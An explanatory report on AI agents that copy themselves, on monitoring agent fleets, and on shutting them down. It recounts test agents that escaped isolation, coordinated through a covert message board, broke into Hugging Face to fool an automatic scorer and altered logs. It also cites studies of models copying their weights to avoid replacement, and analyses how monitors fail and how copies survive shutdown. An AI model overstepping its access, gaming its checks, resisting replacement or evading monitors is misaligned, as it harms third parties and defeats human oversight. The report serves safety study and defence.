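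GLM-5.2, the model that spread through the test network, is far too large to run on a TV box, and the model that did run on the TV boxes did not replicate. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each target. The targets also had no access controls, and the article quotes Anthropic calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

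Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux, made a similar complaint. He pointed out that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, that they had instructions to spread, and that no machine required a password. In a post that Nolan quotes, he called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and argued that it still had not shown what Anthropic claimed. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not shown a rogue AI spreading across real household devices. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems.

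### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic expects small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the company expects small models that copy their own weights to appear soon afterwards. No result published by the end of October 2026 appears to confirm or refute the forecast, but earlier experiments give some idea of how plausible it is.

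Palisade tested two generations of a Qwen model, each with 35 billion weights. The older one gained full control of the target in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy. The newer one gained control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 4 of 31 runs. This fits Anthropic's trend, but it is weak evidence, because if the two models were equally good at producing working copies, all four would still come from the newer one about 9% of the time.

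Models below Anthropic's limit of 30 billion weights have already replicated elsewhere, which is better evidence. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion, copied its own weights in a third of Palisade's runs. It knew its target, which made the search easier, and a separate sub-agent with an empty context window did the copying. Each target also had a data-centre GPU. So on a server, a small model can already do what Anthropic predicts if somebody sets up the right conditions. To run on televisions, it would need to fit into much less memory or coordinate a dozen or more devices to run a single copy. Matching GLM-5.2's score would not show that it could do this, because GLM-5.2 ran on hardware that Anthropic provided.

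### How fast copies could multiply

If the number of copies doubles every *d* hours, then after *t* hours:

*copies = 2 to the power of (t ÷ d)*

Palisade simulated an upper limit in which one agent became 13,000 in 12 hours. That is about 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. Copies in the chain across four countries took almost the same time, averaging about 54 minutes each (161 minutes ÷ 3). The simulated growth is therefore what would happen if every copy always found another suitable machine and never failed.

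Failures slow this down considerably. Suppose each copy makes one attempt every 53 minutes and succeeds with probability *p*. After *n* rounds there are on average:

*copies = (1 + p)ⁿ*

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to reach 13,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds | 53 minutes | 12 hours |
| 33% succeed, Qwen3.6-27B's rate | 2.1 hours | 29 hours |
| 6% succeed, Qwen3.5-122B's rate on the third machine | 10.5 hours | 6 days |
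| One doubling a day | 24 hours | 2 weeks |
| One doubling every three days | 72 hours | 6 weeks |

Anthropic expects replicators on household devices to double in days, so the last two rows are closer to its prediction. Guan and colleagues' worm grew at about this pace, spreading from one machine to about 21 in a week, an average of one doubling every 38 hours. It probably spread faster at first, because easy targets soon run out in a network of 33 machines.

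Any such spread slows when suitable machines become scarce, and it can stop earlier if people remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves. At a success rate of 6%, a copy produces one successor every 15 hours on average (53 minutes ÷ 0.06). If owners typically find and remove copies sooner than that, the population shrinks. At a success rate of 100%, they would have to do so in less than an hour.

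A low success rate therefore does not prevent exponential growth, but it gives defenders much more time. Success rates of 6% and 81% are thus very different results, even though both show that a model can replicate.

### Would it work on real networks?

The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly objected that Palisade's test environments were poorly defended, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues largely concede this. Their machines had no intrusion detection or other protective layers, and each stored its login details where real systems rarely keep them.

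The objection applies strongly to the success rates, which would certainly fall on well-defended machines. It applies less to the rest of the process, because loading a model onto a server takes the same work however the agent got in. Agents are also getting better at hacking, independently of replication. Guan and colleagues' worm read published security notices and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

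Another objection is that model weights are very large. WannaCry was a small program, while Qwen3.5-122B and its accompanying files total about 119 gigabytes. Copying that much takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, or 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Someone monitoring the network should notice the transfer, and a GPU suddenly running at full power is also conspicuous.

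Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI move such files every day. Their agents also transferred the weights in several ways, which makes it harder to write a rule that catches every transfer. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, worked out that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and decided, without any prompting, to download it from there instead. Air and colleagues note that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, while a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. But that median comes from ordinary break-ins, and a careful owner might spot 119 gigabytes of traffic much sooner than a stolen password.

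Smaller models reduce the problem. At half a byte per weight, a model with nine billion weights is a 4.5-gigabyte file, which the same home connection could send in half an hour. The largest models make the agents best able to break into other machines, but they are also the hardest to fit onto those machines. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than five trillion weights. At one byte each, five trillion weights take up 5,000 gigabytes, which would take 11 hours to send at a gigabit a second and would fill the memory of eight servers with eight H100s each.

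Few machines reachable from the internet have large GPUs, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to an agent's spread is probably finding ones it can also break into. They did not test this. More machines would be suitable if the agent's model could fit on a gaming computer.

An agent could also rent its hardware. Air and colleagues put the rental price of a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered whether agents outside human control could earn enough to pay for their hardware. It estimated that capturing 5% of the market for a common kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An agent could not legally open a business account, but METR thought it could probably use shell companies to get around basic identity checks, or buy ordinary gaming GPUs. METR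 found no decisive barrier to large populations of such agents.

METR's argument concerns agents more capable than those of 2024, and its least certain part is the income they would earn. An agent would have to commit fraud well enough to compete with human criminals, while banks and police worked to stop both. At $48 a day each, a thousand copies would need $17.5 million a year for rent alone, and the other copies would have to cover the shortfall of any that earned less than its rent. Hanson's limit on the number of workers would also apply to agents that commit fraud.

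### Would an agent try?

Palisade, the Toronto team and Anthropic all told their agents to spread. Such tests measure whether an agent succeeds if it tries, but provide almost no evidence about whether it would try without being told.

A criminal or a government could deliberately release a replicating agent, and the agent's own inclination to spread would hardly matter, because it would only need to obey. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of Palisade's runs, Opus 4.6 in 10%, and Qwen3.5-122B in 0% to 78%, depending on the machine and the instructions. These refusals offer little protection, because describing the same task as a security exercise often overcame them, and the owner of an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

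An agent that escapes on its own initiative is a different case, and there the evidence is mixed. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task in a setting where they could discover that people planned to shut them down. In some trials, the agent copied itself without an instruction to do so. Air and colleagues cite several similar findings:

- In a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service running and could control a cluster of machines.
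- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced.
- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that described a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took an apparent opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

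In all of these experiments, the researchers built a situation that gave the agent a reason to copy itself. Starting extra copies on a cluster that the owner controls is also much less serious than spreading beyond it, and may be a sensible way to keep a service running. The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, although measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

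Air and colleagues warn that this could change as developers train agents for longer tasks, since an agent that keeps running and controls more machines can finish more tasks. Omohundro and Bostrom made the same argument about goals in general. This possibility is a reason to keep testing for inclination separately, using agents that have ordinary work to do and an easy way to escape.

A closed model would also have to steal its own weights to copy itself outside its owner's systems. If it installed an open-weight model instead, as the Claude and GPT agents did, the new agent would have different weights and might not share the aim that led the first agent to create it. METR doubted that mass replication would be central to a loss of control, because an agent could do serious harm without leaving its developer's systems.

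Once copies exist, however, they may keep spreading even if nothing in their weights inclines them to. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and notes, with small changes. If one copy's notes include an order to keep spreading and another copy drops that order when summarizing its notes, only the first will leave descendants. After many generations, most of the surviving copies would carry the order, regardless of who first wrote it.

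## Can people keep watch over agents that never stop?

People can watch a few agents closely, but a large group produces far more than human reviewers can read. The reviewers fall behind because they check one thing at a time and stop work in the evening, while many agents act at once, day and night.

Detection delay is the time between the start of harmful behaviour and the moment somebody notices it. The damage an agent can do in that time depends on three quantities:

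*harmful actions before detection = agents × actions per agent per hour × hours unnoticed*

An agent that takes a harmful action every 80 seconds takes 45 in an hour. If nobody checks a hundred such agents for the 64 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning, they take 288,000. These totals count all actions equally, although one deletion can matter more than a thousand failed attempts to log in.

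If staff check their agents only from nine to five on weekdays, nobody is watching for 76% of the week. A problem that starts at a random moment waits about 15 hours on average before anyone could see it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent had to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

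The isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, found a way to leave each other messages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

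The table follows the technical report OpenAI published in August, except for the end of the attack, which comes from a summary of Hugging Face's timeline. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this, and some messages between agents |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | An alert went off, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
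| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody noticed |
| 11 July | Got secrets out of Hugging Face at 04:38 and ran commands on its servers at 16:07 | OpenAI did not notice |
| 13 July | Took their last action at Hugging Face at 14:14 | Hugging Face cut off their access |
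| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert went off at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made the connection |

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 199 hours after the first secrets left Hugging Face and six days after the attack ended on 13 July. It was about the agents' separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned of its part in the attack until Hugging Face traced it.

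Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of one of OpenAI's machines and created an administrator account. The time taken to detect a problem is therefore only part of the delay that matters, because somebody also has to understand the alert and act on it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. In the clearest case, staff traced the June alert to the right test and saw that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. They knew this three weeks early but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the message board's significance even after the failure in early July.

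The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected to security tests. The agents also downloaded private code and took many passwords and keys. Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI.

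### What the agents were after

News reports and OpenAI describe the attack as a search for answers to the test. METR thinks instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. However, they believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail them if they had got the flag the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check.

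This explains why stolen answers would have been of little use to agents that already had the flags. It also fits how the attack began, when agents on the board were working on several ways to fool the scorer and some of them turned to Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs. The two accounts overlap, since the five datasets also held solutions, but METR's explains more of what the agents did.

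The agents' written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task and wrong. They joined because they expected the research to help everyone on the board, and because they tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

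*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports one sign of restraint. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that whenever the agents used a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An alarm triggered only by damage would not have detected these commands.

### Reading 70,000 messages

Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each message or file:

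*70,000 × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds ≈ 583 hours*

That is more than 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. To keep up during the attack, reviewers would have had to read almost ten messages a minute, which takes five people working at once. Keeping five people on duty day and night takes about 21 employees working 40-hour weeks.

Thirty seconds may be too little. Many messages were long strings of capital letters, abbreviations and invented agent names, and about 6,000 of the items were whole files. METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

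The agents' reasoning and actions take up much more text. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, they contain nearly two billion words in total. A person reading 340 words a minute would need about 96,000 hours, or 48 working years, to read them all.

METR's team of three had six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise the material. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also more than the team could check properly.

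Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, faced the same problem. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an Italian IT firm, reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations on other companies' systems. On the busiest day there were 7,677, or one every 11 seconds on average. Most of the actions failed. A human intruder would have reason to give up after thousands of failures, but the agents could keep trying with little effort until they found the few methods that worked.

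### Running time, numbers and network access

Without network access to Hugging Face, the agents could not have attacked it, no matter how many there were or how long they ran. The link between them also mattered, because without it the others could not have used what one agent discovered.

Long running times also contributed. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and some of its settings allowed far more than customers can buy. Hard tasks had a similar effect, since an agent with an impossible task never finishes and keeps looking for other ways to do it. The attack faded when many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended at once.

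The effect of having many agents is harder to judge. A large group is more likely to contain an agent that happens to find a gap, and if the agents share a message board, all of them can use what one discovers. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later the first way to extract data, and another was the first to run commands on the servers.

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. But METR could not tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents, which sometimes got in each other's way. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single instance of its research model. That instance drew on what others had posted, so the attack may have depended more on a few dozen agents and a shared notebook than on having 700 attackers.

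METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the account of who noticed what and when comes only from OpenAI.

The attack also happened under unusual conditions. In preliminary experiments afterward, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and harness that customers use, and their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest case. Ordinary customers' agents are therefore much less likely to behave this way, although there are far more of them.

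Other organisations have had problems like OpenAI's, with different models and in different tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and cites an AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

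### Supervision in ordinary work

Supervision is usually more routine, as when a programmer gives a coding agent a job, approves some of its actions and looks at the result. Anthropic's data on Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, show that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

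Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop checking each step in advance and instead watch for signs of trouble. That works well when someone is at the screen and the agent works for less than a minute at a time, as it usually does, but badly when the agent runs overnight.

Agents still need a lot of help with longer jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention gives people a chance to notice problems, and these chances will become rarer as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success on the hardest tasks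 doubled.

Reviewing finished work takes time too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its researchers work. If checking a piece of work takes a third as long as doing it, checking three days' output fills a researcher's whole day. She then has to accept some work unchecked or leave some agents idle. Anthropic already faces this choice with code.

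### Approval before each action

If an agent must ask permission before taking an action, that action cannot cause harm until a person has seen the request, so the detection delay is zero. This method suits decisions that are rare, important and easy to understand, such as a large payment.

People cannot keep watch if agents ask for approval of every decision. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, for example, together make about 375 decisions a second. At 30 seconds per approval, 11,250 people would have to be on duty at all times, which would require about 47,000 employees working 40-hour weeks.

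People who approve many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who approves about 13 requests for each one they reject will find it hard to stay alert for a harmful one.

A company can reduce the load on human reviewers by asking them only about irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these make up about 0.8% of agent actions on its service for software developers. At that rate, the number of people on duty would fall from 11,250 to 90.

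Choosing the 0.8% is the hard part. Reading a file changes nothing and looks harmless, but much of the damage at Hugging Face came from reading files that contained passwords. A rule about irreversible actions would have allowed most of those reads, unless it counted the loss of a secret as irreversible.

### Limits on spending, speed and running time

A limit works even if nobody understands what the agent is doing. If an agent's payment card allows $200 a day, three days of unnoticed spending cost its owner at most $600. Limits on the number of agents, their speed or their running time likewise reduce the other terms in the formula for harmful actions.

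Limits on agents also slow useful work. A cap of ten emails an hour stops an agent from spamming a company's customers, but it also stops the agent from quickly telling all of them about an urgent product recall. Agents are often worth having because they can run for a long time, and OpenAI gave its agents large budgets to find out the most they could do.

Per-agent limits would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The 700 agents took 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, an average of about 25 each. Some agents did far more than others, but an ordinary per-agent limit is much higher than that average. A limit on the agents' combined traffic to Hugging Face would have been better, because no traffic should have gone there from the test.

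Unusually heavy activity is also a useful warning sign. In early July, the agents' activity was so heavy that it brought down the shared service, which led OpenAI to discover that the agents had taken control of it. An alarm set well below the level at which the service failed could have gone off days earlier. OpenAI is now adding alarms for unusual traffic volumes.

The best evidence for limiting running time is that agents joined the message board more often when they were allowed to reason more. This was a single test with many impossible tasks, so it is of little use for setting limits on other work. An easier measure might be to let agents report that a task is impossible and give them credit for doing so.

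### AI monitors

An AI monitor is a model that reads what agents do and raises an alarm or blocks an action. It works all night and at the agents' speed. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers believe better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat of the attack, so preventing one depends heavily on how well such monitors work.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorting its security alerts first detected the intrusion. Other models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the company would have expected this to take days. But the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safety rules did not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one, so Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

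OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended the system to more of its training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 19 July, such a pause would have come at about 13:00, before the agents read the 956 secrets.

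Like the test of OpenAI's earlier monitor, this estimate rests on an incident the designers had already studied. The rule about pausing may be the more important change. In June, staff had an alert and an explanation, and let the test continue because nothing seemed to require a stop. Under the new rule, work stops unless somebody can show the alert is false.

False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. In March 2026, Anthropic described a monitor for Claude Code that wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic's 30,000 agents make about 32 million decisions a day, so a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 130,000 false alarms a day. If one decision in a million were harmful, the monitor would catch about 27 a day and miss five or six, and only one alarm in 4,800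 would be real.

Even so, checking those alarms at 30 seconds each would take 45 people on duty instead of 11,250. Ranking alarms by severity would reduce the number further, but the ranking has to be right. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems detected the attack in progress, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts.

Monitors also depend on accurate records. The agents at OpenAI worked on ways to make the record show a different action from the one they took. METR found altered entries in about 7% of its transcripts. All the changes looked like small, obvious tests, but METR points out that more skilful ones would be harder to find. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. An owner can reduce the risk by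 keeping the records on a system the agents cannot reach.

Monitors may also share the faults of the agents they watch, because models built in similar ways tend to make the same errors. METR saw something like this in its own investigation, where its GPT-5.6 Sol reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer judged that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

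METR found no case in which a reviewer lied, but it could not rule this out. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and its agents had cooperated with others in work they knew was forbidden. Using it to investigate the agents was necessary because no team of people could have read the material in time.

In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research propose a way to rely less on a monitor's honesty. A weaker model, which its owner has more reason to trust, reads everything a stronger model does and picks out the most suspicious items for people to review, since their time is limited. The weaker model is less likely to help the stronger one deceive people, but more likely to overlook a clever trick.

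Reading the agents' reasoning makes up for some of that weakness. At OpenAI, the agents wrote openly about cheating, even while they planned to disguise their actions, and METR saw little interest in disguising the reasoning itself. A fairly simple monitor can catch a plan that an agent spells out. But Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model penalised for writing down bad intentions learned to leave them out and kept misbehaving. Using a monitor's alarms to train a model may therefore reduce the alarms without changing the behaviour.

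## Can agents spread over many machines be switched off?

To stop an agent, somebody has to reach the machines it depends on. This can take seconds if the agent's developer owns them all, but years if they are televisions in strangers' homes. The table covers four cases, from easiest to hardest, and assumes somebody has already noticed the problem and decided to act.

| Where the agent runs | Who can stop it | How | How fast | What survives |
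|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | End the sessions; cut the network or power | Seconds to minutes | Weights, records and anything the agent left elsewhere |
| A customer's computer, calling a developer's model | The developer or the customer | Refuse the account's requests; close the harness | At the agent's next step | Harness, history and notes, which can call another model |
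| Rented computers, with an open-weight model | The cloud company or the customer | Suspend the account | Minutes if the company agrees, much longer if a foreign court has to order it | Copies at other companies and the public download |
| Machines whose owners do not know | Each owner, and sometimes the manufacturer, internet provider or police | Wipe and repair the machine; block its traffic | Months to years | Every machine somebody misses, and the public download |

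### On the developer's own servers

Even a developer that controls every machine an agent runs on has no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one does not stop them. Operators instead order the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips, to end the sessions and start no new ones. If that fails, they can cut the network or the power.

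Deciding to shut agents down usually takes longer than shutting them down. OpenAI began stopping its tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and it now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown would avoid that delay, but it would also act on false alarms and would not start without an alarm. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

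Ending the sessions does not undo what the agents did elsewhere. A stolen password, for example, works until the account's owner changes it. A shutdown can also disable the developer's defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers increasingly use AI to oversee their AI. If the monitoring models run on the same weights as the agents, switching off those weights stops the monitoring too, so the developer needs a second model ready to take over.

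### On a customer's computer

If the developer refuses requests from an agent like Codex, the agent stops at its next step, although a command it has already started may still finish. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, also sells companies an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs to reach other systems. The switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account.

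The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that about 50 kilobytes of text files define an OpenClaw agent. These files are less than a two-millionth of the size of the Qwen model that Palisade's agents installed, and a home connection could send them in a fiftieth of a second. The agent can spread without moving any weights by copying the files to another computer, where a new harness calls the same commercial model.

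Agents that spread this way still depend on the model's developer, who could cut them all off after finding them. Copies using different stolen accounts would look like different customers, but the developer could search for instructions they share. The agent could also switch to another company's model, which may require only a new address and key, though it might then behave quite differently.

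### On rented computers

The developer of an open-weight model such as Qwen can't refuse an agent's requests, because they never reach the developer's servers. The cloud company renting out the computer has to stop the agent instead. It can shut off a rented computer within minutes, as it does when a customer fails to pay, but it first has to find out which customer's computer is running the agent. This is hard because an agent running Qwen looks much like a business using the same model.

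Suppose copies run at ten cloud companies in ten countries, and each company independently has a 90% chance of shutting its copy down within a week. The chance that at least one copy survives is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If one survivor can find new machines and the number of copies doubles every day, there will be about a thousand copies ten days later.

The largest models are easier to contain because they need so much computing power that only a few providers host them, which gives those providers a great deal of control (Import AI, 2025). Projects such as Exo, which pools the power of people's own computers, could weaken this control. Exo joined an Apple desktop to a small Nvidia machine and ran a Llama model 2.8 times as fast as on the desktop alone. That model had only eight billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

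### On machines whose owners do not know

The owner of a hijacked television has no reason to switch it off. A TV box that draws 5 watts uses about $7 of electricity a year at the American household price, too little for anyone to notice on the bill. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic as saying that an agent spread across such devices would be "challenging to shut down, since there's no centralized point to shut off".

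Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that in 2025 criminals already controlled more than 1.8 million Android devices through Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines that one group controls). Suppose a self-replicating agent had spread to that many devices and somebody wiped 99% of them. If the number of infected devices then doubled every three days, the remaining 18,000 could grow back to 1.8 million in about 20 days. Wiping machines is therefore not enough unless somebody also fixes the weakness that let the agent in.

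Police and security companies have long fought botnets. In three of the five below (Kelihos, Gameover Zeus and Mozi), the hijacked machines passed orders to each other, so there was no single server to seize.

| Botnet | What stopped it | What remained or came back |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | From February 2009, companies blocked the web addresses it used to get orders | Nearly a million infected machines six years later |
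| Kelihos (2010) | Four takedowns between September 2011 and April 2017 | A new version after each of the first three |
| Gameover Zeus (2011) | In June 2014, police and companies cut the machines off from their operators | A smaller new version within six weeks |
| Emotet (2014) | In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers, and they later deleted it from infected machines | A new version after ten months |
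| Mozi (2019) | In August 2023, somebody sent the machines a program that shut it down | Little activity |

An earlier attack on Gameover Zeus had failed before the final one. Garrett Graff reported in *Wired* in 2017 that security researchers redirected 99% of its machines in January 2013 but missed a second channel, through which the operator still reached a few machines. Within two weeks, he had regained control of the whole network.

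Infections can last for years when nobody notices them. Asghari and colleagues found in 2015 that nearly a million machines still carried Conficker, although the criminals behind it had abandoned it years before. A shutdown program ended Mozi much more cleanly. The security company ESET found that the program carried a valid signature, so it probably came from Mozi's makers or from police who had obtained their key.

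All five botnets took orders from people, and defenders could block or take over the channel for those orders. An agent that makes its own decisions does not need such a channel. People also had to rebuild the botnets that came back, whereas a surviving agent could rebuild the network itself. However, a running model is easier to spot than an ordinary botnet program, and defenders might mislead an agent by planting false messages in the notes its copies exchange.

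### Why software may be easier to control than animals

In 1859, a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits, and within several decades their descendants had spread across much of the continent. They fed themselves and needed nothing that anyone could switch off. In 1950, the government released a virus that killed most of the rabbits, but the survivors were more resistant to it and the population recovered.

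An agent needs chips and electricity that somebody else owns and usually monitors. Its operator can also pause it and resume it later without harming it, so a mistaken pause may lose only an hour's work, whereas stopping a person or an animal on weak evidence can do serious harm. Netflix has long used a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours to check that the service survives. A developer could test agents in the same way to make sure that the shutdown works before anyone needs it.

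If an agent does something harmful, its developer can also restore it to an earlier state, test it again and correct every instance at once, which nobody can do with rabbits.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions kept control of them. They argue that an AI's abilities give it power only if people let it act on important things, and that companies extend this permission gradually. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would therefore fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a power station.

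Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that people will have to contain a superhuman mind. They don't expect AI to become much more capable than people who use AI themselves. People could then control AI with ordinary engineering, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-outs like household circuit breakers. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. They would rather prepare society for failures than restrict who may have powerful models, because restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

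The attack on Hugging Face provides evidence for both sides. During a test, before the main model involved had any customers, the agents gained access that nobody had given them. This counts against the idea that agents' power is limited to what people permit. But Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off the agents with ordinary security methods, and the Singapore Consensus notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI will become so capable that ordinary methods stop working, even when people use AI to apply them.

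### Why it may be harder

A developer can correct only the copies of an agent that it can reach. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes that AI now runs on phones, laptops and office networks: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." If the machines are in twenty countries, a court order from one country covers only a few of the machines.

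Public downloads also make a shutdown reversible. If defenders removed a replicating agent from every hijacked machine, anyone who had kept the model's weights and the agent's instructions could start it again the same day. Thousands of people have the weights of a popular open-weight model, whereas only two laboratories are authorised to keep the smallpox virus, which caused its last natural case in 1977.

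Some shutdowns would also harm people who depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt business operations overnight. Smaller firms are at greater risk because they often rely on a single model. If hospitals and payment systems relied on a model, officials would hesitate to switch it off, even with good evidence that it was dangerous.

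Sending a correction to every machine at once can also spread a mistake to all of them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not download the repair. Staff had to fix many of them by hand, which took days.

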